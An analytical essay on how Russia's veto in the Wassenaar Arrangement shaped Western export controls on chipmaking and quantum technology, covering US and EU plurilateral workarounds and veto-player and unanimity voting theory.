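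The bureau gave China's military modernisation as its reason, including the use of supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It skipped the usual public comment period "due to the urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions". Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge, gave a similar account three weeks later at a think-tank event, transcribed in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). "We moved out at this point because we felt we needed to," he said. He added that the allies had wanted the United States to show it had "skin in the game", and described the rule as a down payment. CSIS also reports that Chinese companies, expecting controls, were buying equipment as fast as they could, so each month of negotiation would have made the controls less effective.

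The plan to work with the Netherlands and Japan also predated the war in Ukraine. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the US government, recommended that the three countries align their export licensing so that they would normally refuse to sell EUV and immersion scanners to China. The Dutch cabinet had adopted a special framework for chip technology exports on 18 December 2020, according to an earlier letter from Schreinemacher, *Wapenexportbeleid* (Tweede Kamer, 2022).

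Russia was a Wassenaar member in those years too, so the consensus rule may have been one reason a smaller group was attractive. But Wassenaar could not have provided what the commission was asking for, whoever its members were. Its entries name no target country, and each government decides its own licences. Even if all 42 members had agreed to list immersion scanners, the Netherlands could still have approved every sale to China.

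The United States wanted its partners to refuse those sales and to promise not to replace American suppliers. The regime has no procedure for either. The American controls on factories, foreign-made chips and the work of US citizens would not have fitted into a list of goods. Wolf and Weinstein, two American export control specialists, point out that the regimes exist to identify weapons and the items needed to develop, make or use them. Slowing a rival's whole chip industry is a different task, even if the motive is partly military.

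### Wassenaar without Russia in 2023

If Russia had not been a member in 2023 but nothing else had changed, the American rule would already have been in force, and the January talks would still have been necessary for the reasons above. The difference would have begun in March, when governments submit their proposals.

The Netherlands and Japan could have made a reasonable case for their proposals, arguing that advanced chips have military uses and that few other countries could supply the equipment. China was outside the regime, but CSIS estimated that China's leading lithography company was more than 15 years behind the Dutch and Japanese in the chips its machines could produce.

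Other members could still have objected by invoking the founding document's clause on genuine civil trade. They could have pointed out, as the Internet Governance Project did, that military systems typically use older kinds of chip, which weakens the argument that the newest tools are a military concern. They could also have cited CISTEC's observations that the technology was already five or six years old and widely sold, and that some of the 23 items could also make ordinary chips.

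South Korea had a commercial reason for caution, because Samsung and SK Hynix make chips in China and needed special US authorisations to keep supplying their factories there. Members also had to consider Chinese retaliation. CSIS thought fear of it explained why the January understanding was kept secret, and China criticised the Dutch announcement within a day. But many members make no chipmaking equipment and would have lost little by agreeing. No published account shows that a member other than Russia opposed the proposals, so a Wassenaar without Russia might well have adopted them, perhaps with narrower thresholds.

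Even then, the controls would have come too late for what the three governments wanted. The plenary of 30 November 2023 was the earliest that members could have approved them, and members would then have had to change their own laws. Japan put the regimes' 2022 decisions into force on 1 February 2024, according to METI's *国際輸出管理レジーム会合の合意事項等に係る省令改正等の概要について* (2023). That was 14 months after the 2022 Wassenaar plenary, and at the same pace Japan's equipment controls would have taken effect in early 2025, about a year and a half later than they did. If the experts had needed three years, as they can for new technologies, the controls would have taken effect in 2027. Both governments would have needed national controls in the meantime, probably much like the ones they adopted.

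The veto made it harder to extend the Dutch controls across the European Union. If Wassenaar had adopted the Dutch proposal, the EU would have automatically added it to the list that binds all its members. Instead, the Dutch had to inform the other EU governments and hope that they would copy the national measure, under a provision that no country had used before. Schreinemacher doubted that many would do so soon, since few of them had any such equipment to control. She still saw a role for Wassenaar. When a member of parliament suggested in March 2023 that chip-tool producers form a group like the oil exporters' cartel OPEC, she replied that Wassenaar was already the forum for discussing such controls (Eppink and Schreinemacher, 2023, *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel*).

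Kendler said that many US allies have no legal power to control an item until a multilateral regime has adopted it. The Netherlands and Japan turned out to have laws they could use, although The New York Times reported in January 2023 that there were questions about whether the allies had the necessary authority. By keeping an item off the regime's list, Russia could therefore prevent some willing governments without such laws from joining the controls.

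A veto explains more about controls that governments had first tried to agree on in the regimes than about the chipmaking equipment controls of 2023. CISTEC's *「貨物等省令」の一部改正案等に対する意見募集について（速報）改訂版* (2024) draws this distinction, describing Japan's additions of April 2024 as items on which technical discussions in the regimes had matured and treating the 2023 equipment separately. Governments had a nearly finished text for the later items but could not get it adopted, whereas Washington had decided what it wanted on equipment before Wassenaar could have considered it.

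The missing signatures also mattered less for lithography than they would have for most goods. In 2019 Dutch and Japanese companies together sold more than 99 per cent of the world's lithography scanners and steppers (a related type of machine), according to CSIS. Once those two governments had agreed to restrict the advanced models, no other Wassenaar member could supply China with a comparable machine, even though Russia could still block a common list.

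## How do states now coordinate controls without Russia's consent?

When Russia blocks a control in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the governments that want it agree on the wording among themselves, and each then puts it into its own law, a practice known as "Wassenaar minus one". According to CSIS, serious debate began in January 2024, when American and EU officials discussed either excluding Russia from the arrangement or carrying on without it. So far, governments have carried on without Russia but have not excluded it.

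States rely on two main legal devices. The US government requires a licence to export an item to any country, then waives it for countries that have an equivalent control. EU member states accept a control as a commitment, and the European Commission adds it to the list that binds all 27. As a result, most leading suppliers now have similar control lists, but each government still decides for itself which sales to allow.

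### National lists

Before either device existed, governments acted one at a time. The table gives the main national measures of 2024, as CSIS dates them.

| Date in 2024 | Government | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | France | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 11 March | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, semiconductors, additive manufacturing |
| 19 June | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
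| 1 July | Italy | Semiconductors, quantum technologies |
| 6 September | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, technology for the newest transistors, additive manufacturing |
| 7 September | Netherlands | More types of chipmaking equipment |
| 8 September | Japan | Semiconductors, quantum computing, scanning electron microscopes |
| 3 October | Norway | "Critical goods and technologies" |

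These governments built on earlier work. In *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the items in its September rule had already reached "broad technical agreement among our international partners". The law firm Covington says they would previously have gone through Wassenaar. The American, Dutch and Japanese measures also came within three days of each other, so they were probably coordinated.

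Separate national lists worked badly in the EU because goods move freely between its member states. At least seven of them adopted national controls on emerging technologies. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* notes that these could differ in wording, legal form and coverage. A company could send an item from a country that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a Commission vice-president, cited this loophole as a reason for a single list. Member states could copy each other's national lists, as the Dutch had hoped in 2023, but they were not obliged to.

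### The American licence exception

BIS could not simply add the new items to its existing system. For an ordinary Wassenaar item, an exporter looks up the reason for control, then checks a chart to see which destinations require a licence for that reason. The chart works well when all partner countries have adopted the same list. In 2024, Covington explains, they had adopted different parts of it, so no single group of countries would have suited every item.

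BIS therefore created a separate series of entries, with codes ending in 900 to 979, for plurilateral controls, which several willing states adopt in parallel. An item in this series needs a licence for every destination, including close allies, and few of the usual exceptions apply. BIS lifts the requirement item by item and country by country, through a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. The September 2024 rule added 18 entries to the American list and revised nine others.

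Suppose an American company sells refrigerators for quantum computers, many of which work only near absolute zero. Some of these refrigerators fall under entry 3A904. When an order arrives from Germany, the company checks BIS's table, *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). The first version listed Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom for 3A904, so the company could ship to Germany without applying for a licence, provided no other restriction applied to the buyer.

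France was not on that line, although it had introduced quantum controls in February. Unless BIS added France first, an order from a French laboratory would have needed a licence starting on 5 November 2024, when a two-month grace period for quantum items ended. BIS presumes approval for close partners such as France, so the company would probably have made the sale after some delay. BIS presumes denial for China and decides case by case for countries in neither group. The same steps apply to a complete quantum computer, which has its own entry, 4A906.

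A country can also qualify for part of an entry. Under 3A901, which covers certain electronic components, American companies could ship every item to Canada without a licence, but only the items in the entry's first paragraph to Australia. If Australia adopted controls on the rest, Covington expected BIS to update the table.

BIS acted quickly when partners changed their laws. Finland's new export control act took effect on 15 September 2024, a week after Japan expanded its controls. On 17 September, BIS added both countries and Denmark to its table of eligible destinations, according to its *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). Norway introduced its controls on 3 October and was in the table for metal-printing equipment by 1 November. CSIS counted eleven countries that had implemented or announced matching controls, nine of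 them in Europe, but its count leaves out Canada.

It is less clear that the exception persuaded any government to adopt a control. France, Britain, Canada and Italy acted before it existed, and Finland and Japan can hardly have written new rules in the few days after BIS announced it. BIS was rewarding decisions these governments had already made. The exception could still matter to an undecided government, whose companies would get American equipment without a licence if it adopted the controls.

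This informal group does not vote, so no member can veto an addition. Each government chooses its own controls, and BIS alone decides whether they are equivalent to the American ones. This arrangement avoids Russia's veto, but it also gives the partners no formal say over the table that determines their access.

BIS also tried to limit the damage to research. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. A strict version of the new controls could have required licences for many foreign physicists and engineers already working in American laboratories. BIS exempted most existing employees and issued a general licence that lets companies share certain quantum technology even with Chinese nationals, if they report it every year.

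### The European route

The European Commission updates the EU's common list by delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (where the member governments sit) objects. Article 17(1) of the dual-use regulation requires the Commission's changes to conform to commitments that member states have accepted as members of the export control regimes or under treaties. Until 2025 the Commission used this power to copy the regimes' decisions. Its *2024 Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* (2024), for example, followed those of 2023.

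In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission suggested using Article 17(1) more widely. According to Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list*, the Commission wanted to add items that some regime members had blocked but others supported, and it identified the article as a possible way to do so. The argument depends on the article's wording, which refers to commitments that member states have accepted. A state can accept a commitment as a member of Wassenaar even if Wassenaar as a whole has not adopted it.

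The Commission first tried this in 2025. The sequence appears in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025):

1. On 23 May the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement".
2. On 5 June the Commission sent the documents to the Parliament and the Council, and a week later it consulted the group of national export control officials.
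3. On 8 September it adopted the new list. The Parliament then had until 8 November to object, according to WorldECR.
4. The regulation, numbered 2025/2003, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 14 November and took effect the next day in all 27 countries.

The Commission gave the additional items their own "500 series" of codes, much as BIS had done with its 900 series. A quantum computer is 4A906 on the American list and 4A506 on the European one.

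This procedure did not involve Russia, but it still depended on consensus. The Commission relied on all 27 governments having accepted the commitments, so one reluctant government could probably have held up the common control. CEPA's *Export Controls the Keys to Forging a Transatlantic Tech Shield* makes the general point that the EU can act only after its members agree, whereas the US government can act quickly and alone. The EU's advantage over Wassenaar was that its members agreed on this subject.

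The EU added the quantum proposals to its control list almost three years after they failed in Wassenaar in December 2022. It added the changes that Wassenaar adopted in November 2023 after about a year, in November 2024. The veto may therefore have delayed a common European control by up to two years, although technical talks might have taken some of that time anyway.

Once the route existed, blocked items could be controlled as quickly as agreed ones, and the Commission's September 2026 update covered both. The update took effect on 20 November as Regulation 2026/2288, according to *Check your material master*, a guide from the trade software company AEB. The guide lists the new controls on chipmaking equipment under the code 3B501 and those on integrated circuits under 3A501. The equipment controls cover tools for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for EUV lithography and for cleaning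 single wafers. Both codes belong to the 500 series, which suggests that the controls came from the member states' own commitments and not from the Wassenaar plenary.

The European Commission evidently intends to keep using the procedure. Its power to adopt delegated acts ran for five years from September 2021, and in July 2026 it requested another five in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The report describes both copying the regimes' decisions and implementing the extra Wassenaar commitments as ordinary uses of the power.

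Britain has had no vote on the EU's control list since it left the EU in 2020, but it has largely followed the list's format. It introduced national controls on emerging technologies in 2024, then replaced them with 500-series entries in its own list. Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK update their respective dual-use export control lists* quotes the government's explanation that it wanted to avoid having different rules in Great Britain than in Northern Ireland, where EU export control rules still apply.

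The British government prepared another round of export control changes in the autumn of 2026. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) announced changes from the 2025 regime reviews and controls on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials. It attributed the latter controls to Britain's "wider international commitments" without identifying who those commitments were made to. Ministers laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November, due to take effect on 1 December, according to the updated notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

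### What it costs to work without a common list

The clearest drawback is that a buyer can exploit the time between one country's control and the next. *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy*, an article in The Quantum Insider, describes one such case. Britain refused a licence for equipment from Oxford Instruments, one of the few large makers of refrigerators for quantum computers. The Chinese customer, the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences, reportedly bought refrigerators from Bluefors in Finland instead, before Finland's controls were fully in place. According to the International Institute for Strategic Studies analysis that the article summarises, the common EU list has made such cases less likely.

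Something similar happened with chipmaking equipment. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* argues that Chinese companies used the delay between the 2023 agreement with Washington and the later Dutch rules to stockpile older immersion lithography machines. The Netherlands did not require licences for those models until September 2024. Chinese chipmakers have since used the machines to print each layer in several passes, which produces more advanced chips than a single pass would allow.

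A Wassenaar decision would have given all members the same text and roughly the same target year, though it would not have closed either gap immediately.

Export controls still differ within Europe, even with a common EU list. In July 2026 the Commission published a compilation of the national lists still in force, which came from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. Lester (2026), in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, reports that the Dutch list concentrates on chipmaking equipment, while Finland's covers high-performance chips such as the graphics processors used for AI. Spain's also includes quantum computers and surveillance systems. An exporter in Europe therefore has to check the common list, the list of the country it is shipping from, and possibly a neighbour's list.

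Business groups have complained about differences between national controls, according to CSIS. The Confederation of Finnish Industries blamed the difficulty of adding items in Wassenaar for more "unilateral, non-harmonized decisions", and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU said that smaller companies struggled with conflicting national rules. Industry bodies have an interest in lighter regulation, and CSIS reports no figures for what the differences cost. But VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 engineering companies, asked Wassenaar members to adopt the controls under discussion whatever Russia did, so these companies apparently minded inconsistent controls more than the controls themselves.

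Similar lists also do not lead to similar licensing decisions. BIS applies a presumption of denial to licence applications for exporting the new plurilateral items to China. EU governments decide each application nationally, and China received 25 per cent of the bloc's dual-use exports by value in 2024, more than any other destination. That year EU governments authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports and refused 487 transactions, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). These figures show how much trade a general policy of refusal would put at risk, but not how Europe treats quantum computers or advanced chipmaking equipment, because they cover the whole list and predate the 500 series.

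Governments also disagree about which friendly countries are low-risk. Britain's new general licence for dual-use exports includes Singapore, Chile and Uruguay, none of which belongs to any of the four regimes. Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* warns that the EU may not consider the same destinations low-risk. In November 2026 the US government named Singapore as a country where advanced chips are more likely than normal to be diverted. The British and American measures do not cover the same goods, but a company trading through Singapore has to comply with both.

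Another drawback is that many Wassenaar members do not take part. CSIS regards participation by countries such as India and Türkiye as one of the regime's strengths, but its list of governments that adopted the new controls in 2024 includes neither. This matters little at present for lithography machines or quantum refrigerators, since the main manufacturers are in countries that control them. It matters more for goods that many countries can make, and for resale. If a refrigerator is shipped legally to a country without the control, a buyer there could resell it to China without their own government reviewing the sale. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls, with nearly 150 others in a "grey zone".

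Allies' lack of legal powers, which American officials had stressed in 2023, explains only some of these gaps. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025) found that allies can generally restrict some advanced chips and equipment outside the regimes, although they often lack the broader American powers over foreign-made products and named companies. It concludes that allies' willingness to impose controls and their capacity to enforce them also matter.

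Even well-coordinated controls do not stop a determined buyer from building its own supply. Within two years of the first quantum controls, two Chinese organisations had begun factory production of refrigerators they had developed themselves. The institute's analysts describe controls on goods with many suppliers, such as lasers, as friction that raises costs and causes delay. Russia and China can also produce some of the purified silicon that certain quantum computers need, so Western governments cannot deny it to them.

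### Where Washington acts alone

States have coordinated most closely on the technical descriptions of controlled items. Coordination breaks down when the United States wants other governments to refuse particular customers, or to do so faster than they are willing to. This happened in two disputes in 2026, and Russia was not the obstacle in either.

In late April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act, a bill that would give allies 240 days to align with American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American law to the chipmaking equipment their companies export. The committee also approved the STRIDE Act, which would require the State Department to coordinate chip controls with allies. Just Security presents the STRIDE Act as the incentive and the MATCH Act as the penalty.

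McGuire (2025) had made a related proposal in testimony to the same committee. Key allies are exempt from the American rules on foreign-made equipment, and McGuire proposed suspending the exemptions until the allies' restrictions fully matched American ones, to close the gaps left by partial alignment. CNAS (2026) also supported the MATCH Act, judging that allied companies could manage the lost revenue because demand for AI chips was growing so fast. But it wanted the bill to be part of a clearer strategy that would help win over the allies.

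The Dutch cabinet objected that the MATCH Act would infringe Dutch sovereignty because the United States would be regulating exports from the Netherlands. It also feared the bill would harm relations with China. In April 2026, China had issued regulations that let its government forbid foreign companies operating in China from complying with foreign laws it considers improperly extraterritorial. If the MATCH Act became law, ASML might have to break either an American rule or a Chinese one.

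Just Security answers that allies could avoid the conflict by adopting matching controls. The United States would then not need to apply its own law to their exports, which would remove China's legal objection. This may solve the legal problem, but it doesn't address the Dutch government's other worry. China could retaliate against a Dutch control as easily as against an American one, and the Netherlands would have chosen the policy under threat.

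American companies also have a commercial reason to want allied controls to match American ones. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that broad unilateral controls have led Chinese chipmakers to design American tools out of their factories because they no longer consider American suppliers reliable.

The second dispute is over who can use advanced chips and where. Chinese companies cannot freely buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they can rent computing power from data centres in other countries that have them. BIS was due to publish a rule on this, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 19 November 2026, with immediate effect. The rule requires a licence to send such chips to any data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes.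 It also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion.

The 2024 licence exception gives a country easier access if it adopts an equivalent control, whereas the November rule's exemption for the five countries depends on whether the company receiving the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. BIS said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and it mentioned import restrictions and a lower status in the American control system as possible consequences. Japan had taken a rather different approach to Singapore and Malaysia, which its trade ministry suggested in 2024 could be partners in export control.

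The November rule would not have fitted into a Wassenaar list, because it depends on who rents a computer after it has been installed. The American controls of 2022 on factories and people would not have fitted either. But American policy is not wholly unilateral. An executive order of June 2026 called for coordinating quantum export controls with allies, according to The Quantum Insider. Coordination is easier for quantum technology because states have agreed on technical entries for it and its handful of suppliers are in friendly countries.

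### Why Russia is still a member

Members have not expelled Russia, mainly because that would require its consent. Russia is also unlikely to leave. CSIS argues that Russia values membership for the international status it brings and for the power to block proposals that would harm Russian interests. The rare precedents for expelling or suspending a member come from bodies with different rules, such as the South American trade bloc Mercosur, which suspended Venezuela indefinitely in 2016.

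Trying to expel Russia might also lead other members to leave. CSIS warns that it could turn "Wassenaar minus one" into "minus several". Covington says that a few other states, which it does not name, have vetoed additions since 2022 along with Russia. If so, removing Russia would not restore consensus, and the remaining objectors might be countries that the United States and Europe want to keep.

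Founding a new regime would avoid the expulsion problem, but many governments have written the Wassenaar lists into their own law, and the workarounds also depend on Wassenaar. The Commission justified the 500 series by citing commitments that states had accepted as Wassenaar members. If those states dissolved the regime, the Commission would need another legal basis or an amendment to the regulation. Similarly, Covington explains that the American rules for screening foreign investment treat items under multilateral national security controls as critical technologies, but not items under the new plurilateral controls. BIS apparently added a second, parallel control to bring those items within the definition.

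European governments are also cautious for political reasons. A group formed to restrict technology exports to China would be hard to present as neutral, and the European experts CSIS cites think Beijing would take it as a direct provocation and might retaliate against trade and investment. Wassenaar's official neutrality lets a European minister support a control without publicly choosing a side. Some Europeans also want assurance that new controls would not mainly benefit American companies.

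Proposals for a successor differ in how far they would go. Two Swedish industry associations want the EU to set up its own regime outside Wassenaar. CSIS reports that other experts favour small groups modelled on the G7, with important technology producers such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. Just Security proposes a "CoCom 2.0" for chipmaking equipment that would supplement Wassenaar and coordinate licensing as well as lists. Its members would be the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, a leading chip producer that is outside Wassenaar.

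The newer allied groups have not taken on the coordination of export controls. The Quantum Development Group, which has 13 member countries, works on supply chains, research collaboration and investment security. Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, began in December 2025 with a declaration of shared aims but no control list. Such groups can build support for a control, but an exporter still needs a national list to know whether a particular machine requires a licence.

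For most members, keeping Wassenaar and working around it is easier than any of these alternatives, because Russia cannot use its veto to undo the existing list. SIPRI found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle export control instruments, and took this as a sign that many states still value them.

A smaller regime would also have to settle how it makes decisions. The United States put pressure behind the original CoCom by threatening, under a 1951 law, to end aid to any country that allowed controlled goods to reach the Soviet bloc. The Just Security proposal calls for similar pressure behind a new version but does not include a voting rule. If the six governments decided by consensus, the Netherlands could veto the licensing policy that the MATCH Act is meant to impose on it.

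## When does a seat give a member a veto?

A seat gives a member a veto when the body cannot decide without that member's agreement. Every member has a veto under a consensus rule, but under majority rule a member has one only if the majority needs that member. The damage a veto can do depends on what happens if the body fails to decide and whether the other members can act on their own.

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the general theory of veto players to compare national constitutions. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines a veto player as a person or group that has to agree before the status quo can change. Greece has one, because parliament can change a law by itself. The United States has three, because the House, the Senate and the president normally all have to agree. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their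 aims diverge.

By this definition, a body of 42 states that decides by consensus has 42 veto players. If the same states voted by majority, the only veto player would be the body itself, because any state in the majority could be replaced by another. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) gives the European Union as an example. Its ministers normally decided by unanimity until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting, which requires more than half the votes but not all of them. Within five years, the ministers had passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market.

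New members were part of the reason for that change. According to Koenig and Braeuninger (1998), governments relaxed the voting rule because they wanted to adopt 282 measures for the internal market just as Greece, Spain and Portugal were making the membership more varied. Other organisations could also relax their rules when they admit a difficult member, but governments that already have a veto must agree to give it up, so it is easier to settle the rule before the member joins.

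A member can also have a veto under majority rule. Tsebelis points out that if the same three parties always govern together, each of them can stop a law, even though the constitution requires only a majority. Similarly, a member of an international body has a veto in practice if a decision would be worthless without that member's money, factories or compliance.

### Illustrative example: one reluctant member among 42

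Suppose a body has 41 members, and each accepts a proposal with probability 0.99, independently of the others. Under a consensus rule, the chance that all of them accept is

0.99⁴¹ ≈ 0.66

The proposal fails a third of the time even though each member is almost certain to accept it. Adding another member of the same kind lowers the chance by less than one percentage point. Adding one that accepts with probability 0.2 lowers it to

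0.66 × 0.2 ≈ 0.13

The body now passes 13% of such proposals instead of 66%.

Requiring at least two objections to block a proposal would offset the damage from adding the newcomer. A proposal would then pass if the original 41 members all accept, whatever the newcomer does (66%), or if exactly one of them objects and the newcomer accepts (about 5.5%). The total is about 72%, which is higher than the original members' 66% under full consensus.

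The probabilities are invented, and the assumption that members decide independently is unrealistic. Governments often object for the same reasons, so like-minded states would probably agree more often than the example suggests. Sponsors can also weaken a proposal to win over a reluctant member.

### Illustrative example: a member that wants less

Place the possible policies on a line, with the status quo at 0 and stricter controls at higher numbers. Each member has an ideal policy, *i*, and prefers whichever option is closer to it. A member whose ideal is above 0 therefore accepts a proposal *x* only if

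*x* < 2*i*

| Member's ideal | Accepts proposals | Response to a proposal of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Below 24 | Accepts |
| 8 | Below 16 | Accepts |
| 6 | Below 12 | Accepts |
| 2 | Below 4 | Rejects |
| 0 or lower | None above 0 | Rejects |

Members at 6, 8 and 12 can adopt the proposal of 10 by consensus. If they admit a member at 2, they have to weaken the proposal to below 4. If they admit a member at or below 0, they cannot tighten controls at all. Under majority rule, the member at 2 would lose by three votes to one.

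A new member at 7 would make no difference, because it accepts every increase that the members at 6 and 12 both accept. Tsebelis calls such a veto player "absorbed". A consensus body can therefore admit many states with views between those of its existing members and still agree on nearly as much, while a single outlier can block much of what the others would accept.

A member's position can also vary by subject. Russia, for example, accepted controls on submarine motors but blocked those on quantum technology. Admitting a rival therefore does not necessarily block every decision, and founders need to ask how far apart the members are on the specific decisions they plan to make together.

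### The price of unanimity

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which voting rule a rational person would choose before knowing what issues would come up. They weighed external costs, which are the harm a person suffers from decisions that others make, against decision-making costs, which are the time and effort people spend reaching agreement. Requiring more people to agree lowers the external costs but raises the decision-making costs. They concluded that the best rule minimises the sum of the two.

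Only unanimity reduces the external costs to zero. The chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* illustrates this with an oil field that several owners share. An owner with modern equipment may want a common limit on drilling but still lose from the quotas that a majority would choose. Under unanimity, the others have to offer that owner acceptable quotas or pay compensation. Buchanan and Tullock argue that everyone would choose this rule if bargaining cost nothing.

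Bargaining is difficult, however, partly because unanimity rewards stubbornness. Any member can block the agreement and its whole gain, so each can hold out for a larger share. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock compare this with towns where 20 per cent of the neighbouring property owners can block an exception to the planning rules. A developer there needs the consent of just over 80 per cent, which is much easier to get than 100 per cent. An owner who turns down compensation may not find enough allies to block the project, and could end up with nothing.

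Members can also make a threat to hold out more credible by committing themselves in advance, for example by telling voters at home that they will reject anything below a certain threshold. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg 2023) models this and finds that under unanimity an inefficient outcome is always possible, while an efficient one is possible only if the group is small enough and the commitments are likely enough to bind.

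Buchanan and Tullock's theory also includes a test for admitting members. A group should expand as long as the harm from leaving someone out outweighs the extra time and effort of making decisions with them inside. They were writing about how large a government should be to run services such as schools, but a group of states considering a rival must likewise weigh what the rival might do outside against how much it would slow the group down inside.

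This comparison is hardest for groups whose members have very different interests. Unanimity would take them too much bargaining, but they fear one another too much to accept any other rule. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that such groups should decide fewer things collectively. For rivals, this would mean giving a joint body only a few powers, even if they could agree on a voting rule for more.

### The case for consensus

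The main argument for consensus among states is that nobody can make an outvoted government comply. A citizen who loses a vote still has to obey the law, but a state can usually ignore a decision it dislikes. Consensus avoids this problem because every member has accepted the decision. It also makes joining safer, since the other members cannot impose new obligations on a government without its consent.

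Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, turn this argument into a model. Each of *N* governments can take part in a joint action that gives every member a benefit *B*, but only if all of them take part. Participation costs a supporter *L*, which is less than *B*, and an opponent *H*, which is more. If someone could enforce the vote, the group would do best to act whenever the number of supporters reached

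*q*\* = *N* × (*H* − *B*) ÷ (*H* − *L*), rounded up

For example, if the benefit is 1 and the costs are 0.5 for supporters and 2 for opponents, the best rule is a two-thirds majority. With fewer supporters than that, the opponents' losses would exceed the supporters' gains.

Without enforcement, an outvoted government complies only if

*H* − *B* ≤ *U* × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

The left side is what the government saves by defecting once. The right side is what it loses if cooperation then ends. *U* is the average value of each future round, and δ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much governments care about the future. In the example, defecting saves 1. If each round is worth 0.2, governments comply only if δ is at least 0.83. If they agree less often and each round is worth 0.1, δ must be at least 0.91.

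When the condition fails, unanimity is the best rule. Raising the threshold from two-thirds to 90 per cent would not help, because any outvoted government would still have the same reason to defect.

Maggi and Morelli find that majority voting can work among states that usually agree, because they get more from cooperation and so are more willing to accept being outvoted occasionally. Unanimity suits states that often disagree and decisions with high stakes. The EU has followed roughly this pattern, keeping unanimity for foreign policy and the admission of members while deciding most other matters by majority.

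In a body that includes rivals, the disagreements that make a veto damaging also make majority decisions hard to enforce. Side payments can help by compensating the losers, but they encourage governments to exaggerate their objections so that they will be paid.

The model fits rivals imperfectly because it assumes that governments choose the rule without knowing which side of future issues they will be on, and rivals can often predict this. Maggi and Morelli suspect that when some members have a lasting power advantage, the best rule may give a veto only to them, since they would lose least if the organisation broke up. They do not prove this, but the UN Security Council has a similar rule, with vetoes for its five permanent members and not for the other ten.

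Consensus also protects members only from new decisions. A member harmed by the status quo cannot change it if another member refuses. Rae (1975) argues more broadly that people in any political system are vulnerable to the authority of others, so a universal right of consent is impossible.

### Admitting members in sequence

Founders can limit the damage from a future veto by choosing when to admit each member. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that a group can achieve deeper cooperation if it starts with the states that want the most of it and admits the others later.

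The line example gives one reason this could work under consensus. Suppose the members at 6, 8 and 12 adopt a policy of 10 and then admit the member at 2. The status quo is now 10, and the founders can veto any attempt by the newcomer to weaken it. If they had admitted the newcomer first, its veto would have kept the policy below 4.

The drawback is that the newcomer can veto any further tightening. This matters little if the founders' policy stays useful for decades, but if the policy relies on technical limits that new machines soon make obsolete, the rule they have protected becomes less useful every year. Wassenaar's members are in a similar position because their existing list is secure but they struggle to update it.

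Not every successful organisation started with a select group. Gilligan (2004) notes that India joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1948 although it was one of the world's most protectionist states, and that many former colonies later joined with little scrutiny. The founders of the International Monetary Fund wanted as many members as possible. These examples do not show that restricting entry would have been useless. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, points out that even if a broad membership does no harm at the start, an organisation may become less effective as it grows.

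Governments also choose members for reasons other than their willingness to cooperate on the subject at hand. Columbia SIPA's *Who Joins the Club?* reports that geopolitical alignment predicts membership better than economic policy or quality of government. Allies get in faster and with fewer conditions than rivals. Choosing members this way may prevent some vetoes, but it can also exclude a rival whose views on the subject are close to the members' own.

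### What happens if members do not agree

A veto can only preserve the default, which is what happens when a body fails to decide. Tsebelis observes that people should welcome stability only if they like the status quo. Whether a rival's veto is dangerous therefore depends on what the body has to agree to do.

| | The body must agree to restrict | The body must agree to authorise |
|---|---|---|
| If members do not agree | The activity stays allowed | The activity stays forbidden |
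| Who gains from a veto | A member that wants freedom to act | A member that wants restraint |
| Example | Adding an item to the Wassenaar list | Approving a sale to China in CoCom |

The same member with the same voting rights could thus protect trade in Wassenaar and prevent it in CoCom.

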